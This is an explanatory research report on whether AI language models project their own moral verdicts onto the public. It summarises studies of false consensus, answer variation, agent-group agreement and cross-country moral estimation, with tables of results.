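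Krueger and Clement looked at the errors in people's estimates to tell whether they exaggerate how widely others share their views. Suppose that 70 percent of moviegoers like each of actors A and B, and 30 percent like each of actors C and D. A moviegoer who likes everyone but D could guess that 80 percent like each of A, B and C, and that 20 percent like D. Those guesses are 23 points too high on average for the actors this person likes and 10 points too low for D. Guesses of 60 and 40 percent would also favor the person's own taste, but they are only 3 points too high on average for the liked actors, and 10 points too high for D. The person uses their own taste as evidence in both cases, but exaggerates how widely others share it only with the guesses of 80 and 20 percent.

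In the first experiment, 122 students at Brown University agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality test. Later in the session, they estimated what percentage of adults would agree with each one. Students gave higher estimates for statements they agreed with (average correlation .35), which is reasonable by Dawes's argument. But they were also more likely to overestimate agreement with those statements (.16), which his argument doesn't justify. Krueger and Clement warned some students about the bias and showed some the true percentage after each estimate, but neither the warning nor the feedback significantly reduced it, even when students got both.

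In their other experiments, students' own answers affected their estimates more than a stranger's answer did, although each is a single observation. The bias remained even when students had unanimous answers from 20 randomly chosen people. For someone with no other knowledge, those 20 answers would reduce the justified effect of their own answer to about 4 points. Dawes is right that some projection is rational, but people seem to project more than the evidence warrants.

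### When people underestimate agreement

People can also underestimate how common their own views are. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* cites a 1993 study in which college students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with alcohol. Students who were privately uncomfortable therefore underestimated how many others felt the same way. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can occur together with projection. Students who were comfortable with drinking and students who weren't could both have given estimates that were too high, with the comfortable students giving the higher ones.

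Beliefs about political opponents can produce the same kind of error. Suppose a voter condemns tax fraud and thinks that 40 percent of the other party's supporters accept it, when only 10 percent do. The voter then underestimates by 30 points how many of those supporters agree that tax fraud is wrong. Projection may not correct this error, because people seem to project less onto other groups. Krueger and Clement describe an earlier test in which people projected too much onto the general population and their own gender, but not onto groups they didn't belong to.

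People sometimes misjudge how common a view is because of whom they know. According to *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026), people tend to judge how common something is from those around them. If their friends are like them, their own views will seem common. But a minority view that is popular with the best-connected people can look like the majority view to most others, including those who reject it. For example, if 20 percent of a population holds a view but 50 percent of someone's contacts do, the view seems 2.5 times as common to that person as it is.

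### Does Dawes's argument apply to a model?

Dawes's argument works for people because each person belongs to the population whose choices they are estimating, but a model isn't part of that population. Its verdict comes from text by very many people and from its developer's post-training, so it isn't a random draw from public opinion. The model should also have learned far more about people from that text than it could from one verdict. If that information is worth 1,000 observations, then under the formula above, two models with opposite verdicts should differ by only a tenth of a percentage point in their estimates of how many people hold a given verdict.

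A model's verdicts can still correlate with its estimates across many acts without the model projecting its own view onto people. If most of its training text condemns an act, the model may call the act wrong and also correctly predict that most people would. To find out whether the verdict affects the estimate, researchers have to change the verdict while keeping the act the same.

Choi and colleagues tested this using the stories of Ross and colleagues. The only earlier work they found on the false consensus effect in language models covered medical questions, and its prompts told the model what most of its colleagues believed. A model might agree with its colleagues just to conform, which is different from assuming that others share its view.

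Between February and June 2024, researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model role-played 40 undergraduates, ten for each combination of two genders and two backgrounds, Korean and European American. The prompt presented a story and asked what the student should do. The researchers wrote one of the two options into the model's reply and then asked what percentage of "your peers" would choose each option. They ran each pairing of character and story once with each option.

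GPT-4's one-sided choices on the term paper were typical. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, the model picked the same option for all 40 characters when it could choose freely. In the supermarket story, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 always signed, and Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral always refused.

The table shows projection in percentage points, with the students of Ross and colleagues for comparison.

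| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space program | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| Mean | 7.8 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

None of the 16 differences for models is negative, and 12 are statistically significant. On average, the models projected less than the students did, but on the space program, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 projected about twice as much. Choi and colleagues didn't notice this because they compared the models with 17.2, the students' average for all four stories.

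The results also depend heavily on the story. In the term paper story, Claude 3 Opus estimated for every character that 60 percent of people would choose whichever option it had been assigned. In the traffic ticket story, it estimated that 70 percent would pay the fine, regardless of its assigned option.

The significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 40 characters differ only in name, gender and background, and the experimenters set the temperature to zero to remove most of the randomness from the answers. Forty near-copies of one prompt don't provide as much evidence as 40 people would. The study effectively has one result per model for each of four stories.

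### Did these models overestimate support for their own choices?

Projection doesn't answer this, but the published figures allow a rough check. If a model always signs the release when it can choose freely, writing "sign" into its reply just reproduces the conversation it would have had anyway. Its estimate in that condition can be compared with what the Stanford students chose. There are ten such combinations of model and story, leaving out the space program. (That story is about reviving the program, but the prompt asks whether to vote for or against a "cutback", so it isn't clear which side a model is choosing.)

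The model underestimated support for its own choice in seven of the ten combinations and overestimated it in three. The average agreement gap was −5 points. The two largest overestimates came from Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral in the supermarket story. Both refused to sign and predicted that about 64 percent of their peers would refuse too, but only 34 percent of the students did. On the term paper, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus chose to write alone and predicted that 60 percent would do the same, while 80 percent of the students did.

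Stanford students of the 1970s are a poor comparison group for the characters the models played, so these gaps are rough. But they suggest that a model can project its own view onto others and still underestimate support for its choice, as the majority did in the human version of the term paper story.

### What assigning the choice does

The experimenters picked each option themselves, so the choice is not evidence about the public, and a model that knew this should ignore it. But the conversation shows a student who has made a choice, and as Dawes argued, someone who knew nothing else about students could reasonably treat that as one observation. A 20-point difference would be justified only if the model's other knowledge of students were worth about four observations, and it seems to be worth far more.

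The role-play creates a more serious problem. Real students show the false consensus effect, so a model that accurately imitates a student should show it too, even if the model's own estimates of public opinion don't depend on its verdicts. The supermarket story provides slight evidence of such imitation. In a 2019 study of people, the effect was 39 points among Korean students and 9 among American students. For GPT-4, it was 15.5 points when the model played Korean characters and 1 point when it played Americans. For Claude 3 Opus, it was 31 and 20. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral showed little difference between the two groups. An experiment without characters would better test whether a model projects its own view.

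Choi and colleagues also tried adding text to the prompt before asking for the estimate. The table gives projection in the supermarket story.

| Added text | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Argument for the assigned option | 20.0 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 47.9 |
| Argument for the other option | −9.5 | −29.5 | −3.3 | −33.0 |
| Unrelated reasoning | 19.5 | 27.7 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

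An argument for the other option reversed the effect in all four models. Claude 3 Opus, for example, gave a higher estimate for signing when it had supposedly refused than when it had supposedly signed. The argument in the prompt mattered more than the assigned choice, which suggests that these models were partly following whichever option the conversation supported. It is harder to explain why reasoning unrelated to the supermarket story raised LLaMA 2's projection from 1 point to 37. In the space program story, opposing arguments reduced projection to zero for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and reversed it only for LLaMA 2.

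Asking the models to reason step by step before estimating often reduced projection, but not reliably. In the supermarket story, Claude 3 Opus's projection fell from 25.5 points to 6.6, and to 2.3 when the model also reviewed its reasoning. GPT-4's projection stayed at about 8 points with step-by-step reasoning, but rose to 24.5 when it also reviewed its reasoning. In the space program story, reasoning reduced GPT-4's projection from 20 points to 0.3. Many current models reason by default before they answer, so the results from 2024 may not describe them well.

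The stories are also a weak test of moral projection. The traffic ticket story comes closest to a moral question, because the driver knows that the recorded speed is correct and has to decide whether to contest the ticket over other errors. The models projected least in that story, between 0 and 9.3 points, but one story isn't enough to show that they project less on moral questions.

### Testing newer models

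*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds the experiments of Ross and colleagues for AI agents, including the four stories, the questionnaire about personal traits, and a scenario in which the participant decides whether to wear an advertising board. The agents make their own choices instead of being assigned them, then estimate how many of their peers would choose the same. But if a model always chooses the same option, there will be no estimates from agents that chose the other option to compare.

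Newer models may also recognize the stories, because the 1977 paper is famous, and could repeat its findings from memory. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) studies classic psychological effects in AI agents with this contamination in mind. Testing models on new moral dilemmas would reduce the problem.

Some evidence suggests that models can separate their own assessment of a view from its popularity. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) describes a pilot test in which 80 percent of models' plausibility ratings were 2 or lower. When the researchers instead asked what proportion of people in society hold the view, with 3 meaning about half and 5 almost everyone, only 47 percent of the ratings were that low. The models thus often expected a view to be more popular than its plausibility rating would suggest. But the two questions measure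 different things, so the drop from 80 to 47 percent isn't an estimate of projection.

### Asking for the model's view and the majority's view separately

In their common-sense study, Nguyen and colleagues compared each model's own view, and its prediction of the majority's view, with the answers of 2,046 people, about 23 per statement. They didn't assign views to the models. They asked each question in a separate chat, so a model's answer about other people could not simply follow from a verdict earlier in the conversation, as it could in Choi and colleagues' experiment.

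The models' own answers differed from their predictions of most people's answers only about 10 percent of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models projected their views onto people, since a model that agrees that a ball is round, and expects most people to agree too, is right both times. Statements where the model disagrees with most people are a better test of projection.

The published averages give a rough idea of what happened in those cases. Nguyen and colleagues scored how often a model's own answer matched the human majority and how often the model correctly predicted that majority. The two scores were about equal for most models, and the combined score averaged 72 percent. If both scores were 72 percent and the two answers differed on 10 percent of statements, the average model's results per 100 statements would be as follows.

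| | Predicts the majority correctly | Predicts it wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the majority | 67 | 5 | 72 |
| Model disagrees with the majority | 5 | 23 | 28 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the average model disagreed with most people on 28 of every 100 statements. On 23 of those 28, it wrongly predicted that most people would agree with it. If its predictions had been equally accurate whether or not it agreed with most people, it would have made that mistake on only about 8.

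This is strong evidence that the models' verdicts and predictions tend to be wrong together, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. A model that misinterprets an aphorism could get both answers wrong for the same reason. The human majority is also uncertain when 23 people are almost evenly split. People may show the same pattern, but the paper doesn't report how often their two answers differed.

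The models' two answers differed most often on statements that were mainly aphorisms. For "Life is not separate from death it only seems that way", 19 of the 35 models gave different answers. Some moral and political statements also ranked high, with 14 models giving different answers about supporting abortion and a woman's right to choose, and 14 about a path to citizenship for illegal immigrants. A good number of models at least distinguished their own view from the public's on these contested items, though the published list doesn't show in which direction they differed.

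An appendix figure sorts the statements into ten bands by the percentage of people who agreed. For each band, it shows how likely several models were to answer "yes" when asked whether most people would agree.

These probabilities can't be read as the models' estimates of the percentage of people who agree. A model that knew the exact percentage would nearly always answer "yes" when 60 percent of people agree and "no" when 40 percent do. If its probability of "yes" were read as an estimate, it would seem to overestimate agreement by about 40 points in the first case. Most of the models' probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

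### Predicting what people do and what they think is right

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests newer models on the clearly moral question of whether to report a crime when the witness may know the offender. The crimes range from minor to critical, and the offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether they would report it themselves.

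The models answered that reporting the crime was right, and that they would do it, in more than 90 percent of cases on average. They predicted that people would report it in only about half. In one example, a best friend breaks into a home to steal valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report the friend but that people don't, because loyalty can outweigh the duty to report. The closer the relationship between witness and offender, the less often the models predicted that people would report the crime.

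These models clearly didn't assume that people would do what the models said they would do themselves. But they may still have assumed that people share their moral verdicts. Someone can think it right to report a brother and still not do it, so a model could correctly predict that few people would report him while overestimating how many think that reporting him is right. To test this, the study would need a fourth question asking how many people think reporting is right. Asking for a percentage would also help, because a count of yes-or-no answers isn't an estimate of that percentage.

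The paper also compares the predictions with human judgments and gives a mean absolute error of 22.7 points, or 25.4 in its appendix. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, but they said whether each crime *should* be reported, while the models predicted whether people *do* report it. If 85 percent of people thought a crime should be reported and 40 percent would report it, a model that correctly predicted 40 percent would be scored as 45 points off. The researchers acknowledge that they can't assess how accurately the models predict real behavior.

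Ross and colleagues, and later Choi and colleagues, also asked what people would do. Their results therefore can't directly show whether people or models overestimate how many others share their moral judgments, even when the story raises a moral question, as the traffic ticket story does. A driver may think it dishonest to contest a correct speeding charge and still contest it to save $20.

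## Do a model's own answers vary as much as people's do?

A model's own answers usually vary less than people's. A model asked for its verdict on the same dilemma dozens of times tends to repeat itself, even where a group of people would be divided. Researchers often describe this in terms of agreement. The title of Shao's paper says that groups of models "overstate consensus", and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models exaggerate majority effects. This evidence alone can't establish that models overestimate how many people agree, because a model's verdicts aren't estimates of what the public thinks.

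The comparison also mixes two kinds of variation. People's answers vary mainly because people differ from one another, while a model's answers vary because chance affects which words it writes. Dickerson and colleagues don't treat a model as a population, but they argue that whether its answers are as spread out as people's matters in practice, because many users may consult the same system.

Narrow answers can show that those users would nearly all get the same verdict, and that a researcher who used the answers in place of a survey would miss much of the disagreement. They don't show whether the model could describe that disagreement if asked. In the study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5's estimates of the share of people giving each answer misplaced half as many answers as its repeated ratings did, so a model can contain much more information about people's opinions than its verdicts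 reflect.

### Everyday dilemmas

Russo and colleagues had an average of 32 human judgments for each of their 1,618 Reddit dilemmas, and they asked each model for the same number. The standard prompt, which didn't mention anyone else's opinion, told the model to act as an impartial moral evaluator, call the behavior acceptable or unacceptable, and give a reason.

The GPT models' share of "acceptable" answers differed from the commenters' share by about 25 percentage points on average, and the Claude models' share differed by about 28. The gap was small on dilemmas where commenters largely agreed and larger where they were more divided. On the most contested dilemmas, it was about 34 points for the GPT models.

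These differences are absolute values, so they don't usually show whether the model or the commenters were more one-sided. But when commenters split 50 to 50, any difference means that the model's answers were more one-sided. A difference of 34 points implies that the GPT models split roughly 84 to 16 where people split about evenly. Chance explains a little of this, since 32 answers from a model that was truly divided 50 to 50 would still differ from an even split by about 7 points on average. The rest is good evidence that the models' verdicts vary less than people's on contested dilemmas.

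The average over all the dilemmas is harder to interpret. Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into five bands by the size of the human majority, from 50–60 percent to 90–100 percent, with about 324 dilemmas in each. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would miss by the size of the minority, which is about 45 points in the most contested band, 5 points in the clearest one and 25 points overall. These figures are this report's own calculations from the midpoints of the bands. The GPT models scored about the same overall as this hypothetical model, whose answers show which side is larger but not by how much.

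However, the GPT models did better than the benchmark on the most contested dilemmas, so to end up with a similar average they must have done slightly worse on the others, probably because they sometimes took the minority's side. The average difference of 25 points therefore reflects both answers that vary too little and answers that favor the minority's verdict.

The amount of variation also depends on temperature, a setting that the researcher controls. The results above come from a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness, the average difference rose from 25 to 34 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 29 to 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Changing the temperature doesn't change what a model has learned about people, so the variation in its answers doesn't measure its beliefs about the public.

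Russo and colleagues tried two ways to make the answers more varied. Giving the models ages and genders drawn from the forum's users didn't help; the average difference was 29 points. Pooling the answers of different models reduced it to 22 points, only slightly below the best single model's. The models must often have given the same verdicts, or pooling their answers would have helped more.

In an earlier version of the paper, Russo and colleagues reported that the models usually answered "acceptable" on contested dilemmas. This was after they had rewritten the posts as neutral retellings, partly to stop models from siding with the narrator. On the original posts, the models' answers were close to the commenters' when more than 90 percent of commenters supported the narrator, with a divergence of 0.12, where 0 is a perfect match. The divergence was over 0.35 when more than 90 percent condemned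 the narrator. After the rewriting, the first figure was still 0.12 and the second fell to 0.14.

People who ask a chatbot about their own behavior usually tell the story from their own side, as the original posts did. A model may then approve of something that nearly everyone else condemns. If it also expected most people to approve, the agreement gap would be large, but it could side with the user and still correctly say that most people wouldn't. The experiment didn't measure how many people the models expected to approve.

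Most users also see only one reply, as Russo and colleagues point out. Even if a model's answers matched the public's split, each user would get a single verdict and would learn about the split only if the reply described it.

### Choosing between two patients

Dickerson and colleagues studied a higher-stakes choice between two patients who need the only available kidney. The patients differ in age, drinking before diagnosis, or number of dependents. The researchers gave each model 14 such pairs from an earlier study of people, 60 times each, for 840 answers per model. The table shows how often an answer went against the majority choice.

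| Respondents | Answers against the majority choice (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 17.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o | 2.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 |

Llama 3.3 70B's figure amounts to 2 answers out of 840. Claude 3.5 Haiku varied the most of any model, but only about a third as much as people did.

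The "majority" here seems to mean the majority within each group. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer, while most people preferred the one with more. Haiku's figure in the table would be much higher if it counted departures from the human majority. A model can therefore be very consistent in a choice that most people disagree with.

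A second experiment suggests that some models are consistent because they follow a fixed rule, which gives the same answer however closely the other considerations are balanced. It compared the models with 289 people who had judged all 28 pairings of eight patients, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally favored younger patients, but might choose an older one if the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

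Dickerson and colleagues also used scenarios from a study of how stable people's moral preferences are. In some, one patient had the advantage on every attribute that mattered. Typically more than 90 percent of people chose that patient, and the models did too. In others, the attributes conflicted and people disagreed. In several of these, most models preferred the patient whom most people had rejected. For example, the models often would not let a patient's child dependents outweigh a record of serious crimes, whereas people sometimes did.

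These contested scenarios would make a good test of stated agreement. A model that consistently picks the less popular patient would have a large agreement gap if it predicted that most people would do the same, but it might have no gap if it predicted that most would disagree. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking the model what percentage of people would choose the same patient, but the study asked only for the choice.

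#### The option to flip a coin

A forced choice could make models look more decisive than they are, so the researchers repeated the first experiment with the option to flip a coin. People used it in nearly all the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but still much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin flip with statements that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that the two are too similar, or that the model needs more information. The wording somewhat affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

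Training can make models express indecision more often, but in one study it did not teach them to do so in the same cases as people. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people, some of whom had expressed indecision by choosing to flip a coin. The models never expressed indecision before the training and often did afterward. But more than 60 percent of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not express indecision in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had been undecided.

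Someone can be certain that the younger patient should get the kidney and also know that people disagree about it. The coin-flip results show that the models choose decisively, which could mislead a user about how contested the question is. The results don't show what the models would say if the user asked them how much people disagree.

### Agreement on verdicts and on reasons

The variation described so far comes mostly from asking one model repeatedly. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) instead compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers selected 500 short items from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions, and had three people label each one, for example by deciding whether an act was morally wrong or whether an excuse was reasonable.

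Annotators agreed with one another on 88.1 percent of labels, slightly less than the three models, which agreed on 91.2 percent. If all the items were equally contested, those figures would correspond to majorities of about 94 and 95 percent. The researchers had picked short, clear items, so we can learn little from the study about questions that divide people. The results do suggest that someone who asks a second chatbot an ordinary moral question will usually get the same verdict, and may mistake that for independent confirmation.

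The differences in reasons were much larger. For three of the five kinds of items, annotators and models also chose reasons, such as harm, honesty or keeping a promise, from a fixed list. The table shows how closely their choices matched. Where they could choose several reasons, the figure is the number of reasons that both respondents in a pair chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Where they could choose only one, it is the percentage of pairs that chose the same reason. The last column also includes four smaller open models.

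| Reasons compared | Between annotators (%) | Between the three models (%) | Between annotators and models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why an everyday act is wrong (several) | 42.0 | 68.7 | 35.0 |
| Moral principles behind judging an excuse (several) | 26.5 | 47.8 | 23.5 |
| Main reason for judging an excuse (one) | 63.2 | 76.7 | 53.7 |
| Why treatment is fair or unfair (one) | 72.7 | 76.0 | 64.8 |

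For everyday acts, the models' reasons overlapped 27 points more than the annotators' reasons did. On labels, the difference was only 3 points. The models also had less in common with annotators than annotators had with one another. A model can therefore match people's verdicts without capturing the range of reasons behind them.

Russo and colleagues found the same narrowness in the explanations for the Reddit verdicts. They sorted the values mentioned in those explanations into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common. Nine values were on both lists, so the models mostly appealed to values that are also popular with people, but did so far more often. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

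A model that rarely uses some of people's reasons for objecting to an act might underestimate how many people object. But a model can leave a reason out of its own explanation and still account for it when estimating what other people think. Neither study had the models estimate how many people would agree, so neither shows which is the case.

### Groups of model agents

Models' answers can become even more alike when the models talk to one another. Shao replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle about cards, using model agents in place of the people. The agents began with the same disagreements as the people but ended up agreeing far more often.

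In the initial comparison, groups of agents reached full agreement 62 percentage points more often than human groups in the model's ordinary chat mode, and 72 points more often in its reasoning mode. Much of this difference arose because about a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. One silent member with a different answer was enough to keep a group from counting as unanimous.

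For a fairer comparison, Shao looked at the 45 groups in which every person had spoken. Of these human groups, 51.1 percent ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2 percent of the agent groups in chat mode and 95.6 percent in reasoning mode. These differences of 34 and 44 points are the more informative ones. A separate analysis of 98 groups, using only the answers people had submitted, gave nearly identical results.

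Another test shows that discussion accounted for only part of the agreement. When agents in chat mode couldn't see one another's messages, full agreement fell from 87 percent to 31 percent, so most of it had come from discussion. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100 percent to 91 percent. Those agents, all copies of one model, mostly reached the same answer without discussion, even though they had started from different ones.

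When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, the agents in reasoning mode still agreed in 98.7 percent of groups, but 74 percent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement between copies of a model is therefore poor evidence that the answer is correct or that people would accept it.

The result may not extend to moral questions. Shao mentions a subjective task on which groups of agents instead converged too little. The experiment shows that simulated discussions can misrepresent how human discussions end, but a model that took part in one might still accurately estimate, if asked, how often human groups reach full agreement.

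### Where models hesitate more than people

Models aren't always more decisive than people. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) compared four inexpensive, widely used models with users of r/relationship_advice, another Reddit forum. The models saw only the text of a post and could reply freely. For each of 11,565 posts, van Nuenen compared the models' replies with the highest-voted suitable comment, using word lists to detect features such as advice to leave a partner.

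On 153 of the posts, at least 70 percent of the suitable comments used language about leaving. Many of these posts described abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety. The models recommended leaving about half as often as people did. They used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, but tended to follow them with sympathy or suggestions to reflect and communicate. The models seem to have identified the same problems but told the user to act less often.

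The difference between models and people doubled, from 0.17 to 0.34, when van Nuenen raised the agreement required among commenters from 50 percent to 80 percent. Some of this increase comes from how the posts were selected, because a stricter threshold picks posts where people's comments strongly favor leaving, but doesn't select on the models' replies. Still, the difference should have grown less if models became more direct as cases became clearer to people.

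The forum is also an unusual comparison because its voting system rewards blunt, confident advice. Van Nuenen chose it for that reason, since it makes the contrast with models easier to measure. Friends or family might be more cautious. The study therefore shows that these models were more hesitant than one outspoken community, but they may not be more hesitant than people in general.

On r/AmITheAsshole, by contrast, models matched people well on dilemmas where people nearly all agreed. One likely reason is that Russo and colleagues made the models choose between two verdicts, while van Nuenen let them write open-ended advice. A model can call a partner's behavior unacceptable when choosing a verdict but suggest an honest conversation when giving advice.

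This hesitation is a problem for anyone who treats a model's answers as its beliefs about the public. By that reasoning, models' uniform choices between kidney patients would show that they overestimate agreement, and their cautious relationship advice would show that they underestimate it. But a model that avoids telling someone to leave an abusive partner may still predict that nearly everyone else would. Van Nuenen considers it plausible that the caution comes from training that discourages models from giving risky instructions.

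*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 220 United States Supreme Court opinions. Fourteen questions covered the philosophy behind each opinion, such as whether it leaned toward natural law, which ties law to morality, or legal positivism, which separates the two. Models and three law-trained annotators could choose either side or answer "Unknown/Hard to Say".

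The annotators agreed with one another only 69 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues sorted disagreements between a model and an annotator into three types. In the first, the two gave opposite answers. In the second, which they called "uncertain", the model chose "Hard to Say" and the annotator took a side. In the third, "overconfident", the model took a side and the annotator chose "Hard to Say". The coin-flip experiment had no such breakdown for its main results, so it could show that models were undecided less often than people, but not whether they were undecided about the same cases.

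An "uncertain" answer in this study still isn't an estimate of disagreement, because the model was interpreting a judge's text and may have found it unclear without expecting other readers to be divided. However, the five questions on which annotators agreed most with one another were also the five on which models agreed most with annotators, a pattern similar to the one in the Reddit dilemmas.

A second task in the study shows how a model can give one-sided answers about a divided group. In each of 110 cases, the majority opinion and a dissent gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no legal question. The researchers had the models predict a judge's answer without telling them the judge's identity or views. On average, the models gave the majority opinion's answer 91 percent of the time, although half of the answers they had to predict came from dissents.

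The models may have remembered the rulings or found the winning arguments more convincing. Or they may have known that the justices were divided and given the more likely answer each time. The researchers would have had to ask the models for the vote count to learn how divided they thought the justices were.

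## Are the estimates worse for some countries and groups?

A model's estimate of how many people hold a moral view can be right for one country and badly wrong for another. In surveys, most people in Japan but almost no one in Pakistan said that drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, so no single estimate could fit both countries.

Suppose a model calls an act wrong and estimates that 85 percent of people would agree. The observed share is 84 percent in country A and 55 percent in country B, so the agreement gap is 1 point in A and 30 points in B. The gap for both countries together depends on how researchers combine them. If B has nine times as many people as A, the combined gap is 15.5 points when each country counts equally and about 27 points when each person counts equally.

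The model might have estimated 85 percent because the question didn't name a country, or because it has little information about B. Naming B in the prompt helps to tell which. If the estimate then drops to 55 percent, the problem was the vague question, but if it stays at 85 percent, the model is wrong about B.

Models seem less accurate for poorer and non-Western countries, but most of the evidence is about general moral values or climate policy, not judgments about particular acts.

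### Moral values in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) tested whether models can accurately estimate how strongly people in different countries hold six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 90,802 people in 48 countries rated statements about the six values from 1 to 5. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to estimate how the average person in each country would rate the same statements. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 responses. They also ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's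 Gemini Pro, which, like the OpenAI models, are now old.

The standard questionnaire on these six values has 36 statements. According to *The immorality of too much money*, people rate each one from "Does not describe me at all" to "Describes me extremely well". They are therefore describing themselves rather than judging an act.

The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Among individual values, estimates for care and authority tended to be too high in Western countries, while those for equality and purity were too low in most countries. Overall, errors were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4o was also more accurate for Western countries, according to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping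 in Large Language Models* (2026).

Dolan gives the direction of these errors but not their size. The researchers measured each country's overall error by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared errors on the six values. If a model puts care half a point too high and purity half a point too low, and gets the other values right, the distance is 0.71. The distance has no sign, so the direction of the errors has to come from the separate values.

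The researchers suspected that models, like people, attribute more moral concern to familiar groups than to unfamiliar ones. But a model that ignored the country and gave the same mid-range answers for all 48 countries would also overestimate concern where people report the least and underestimate it where they report the most. If Western countries are at the low end, such a model would produce the same pattern without favoring the West. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) did find that models understate the differences between countries' moral judgments.

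The result doesn't seem to depend on English or on one questionnaire. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated non-Western moral concern. A different questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, showed a similar pattern. But the main survey was online, so its participants may have been more educated and globally connected than most people in their countries.

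### Average concern and agreement

A united public and a divided one can have the same average level of concern, so an error in estimating a country's average doesn't tell us whether a model also misjudged how much people there agree.

Errors in the estimated average can still affect the majority that the estimate implies. The majority is the share of people on the more common side of the scale's midpoint, 3. The table gives hypothetical examples, assuming that both the real scores and the model's estimate of them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

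| Value | Observed average | Estimated average | Observed majority (%) | Implied majority (%) | Consensus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, where most people score high | 4.0 | 4.5 | 84 | 93 | +9 |
| Purity, where most people score low | 2.5 | 2.0 | 69 | 84 | +15 |
| Purity, where most people score high | 4.0 | 3.5 | 84 | 69 | −15 |

Underestimating purity by the same half point can overstate or understate agreement within a country, depending on how people there score. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) reports that in large American and British samples, care scores clustered near the top of the scale and purity scores near the bottom. Overestimating care and underestimating purity would therefore both tend to overstate agreement in those two countries. Where most people score high on purity, underestimating it would tend to understate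 agreement. We can't tell from the 48-country results alone whether the models expected too much or too little agreement within countries.

### Perceived support for climate action

In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, models estimated percentages, which makes the errors easier to interpret, but the subject was climate policy. The study uses a survey in which 129,902 people in 125 countries said whether they would give 1 percent of their household income each month to fight global warming, and estimated how many others in their country would.

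Four models predicted the average of those estimates for each country. They didn't predict how many people were actually willing to contribute, which the survey measured and some of the prompts included. The table shows their mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Information in the prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name only | 7.6 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
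| Country name and actual willingness | 5.4 | 5.4 | 13.8 | 14.9 |

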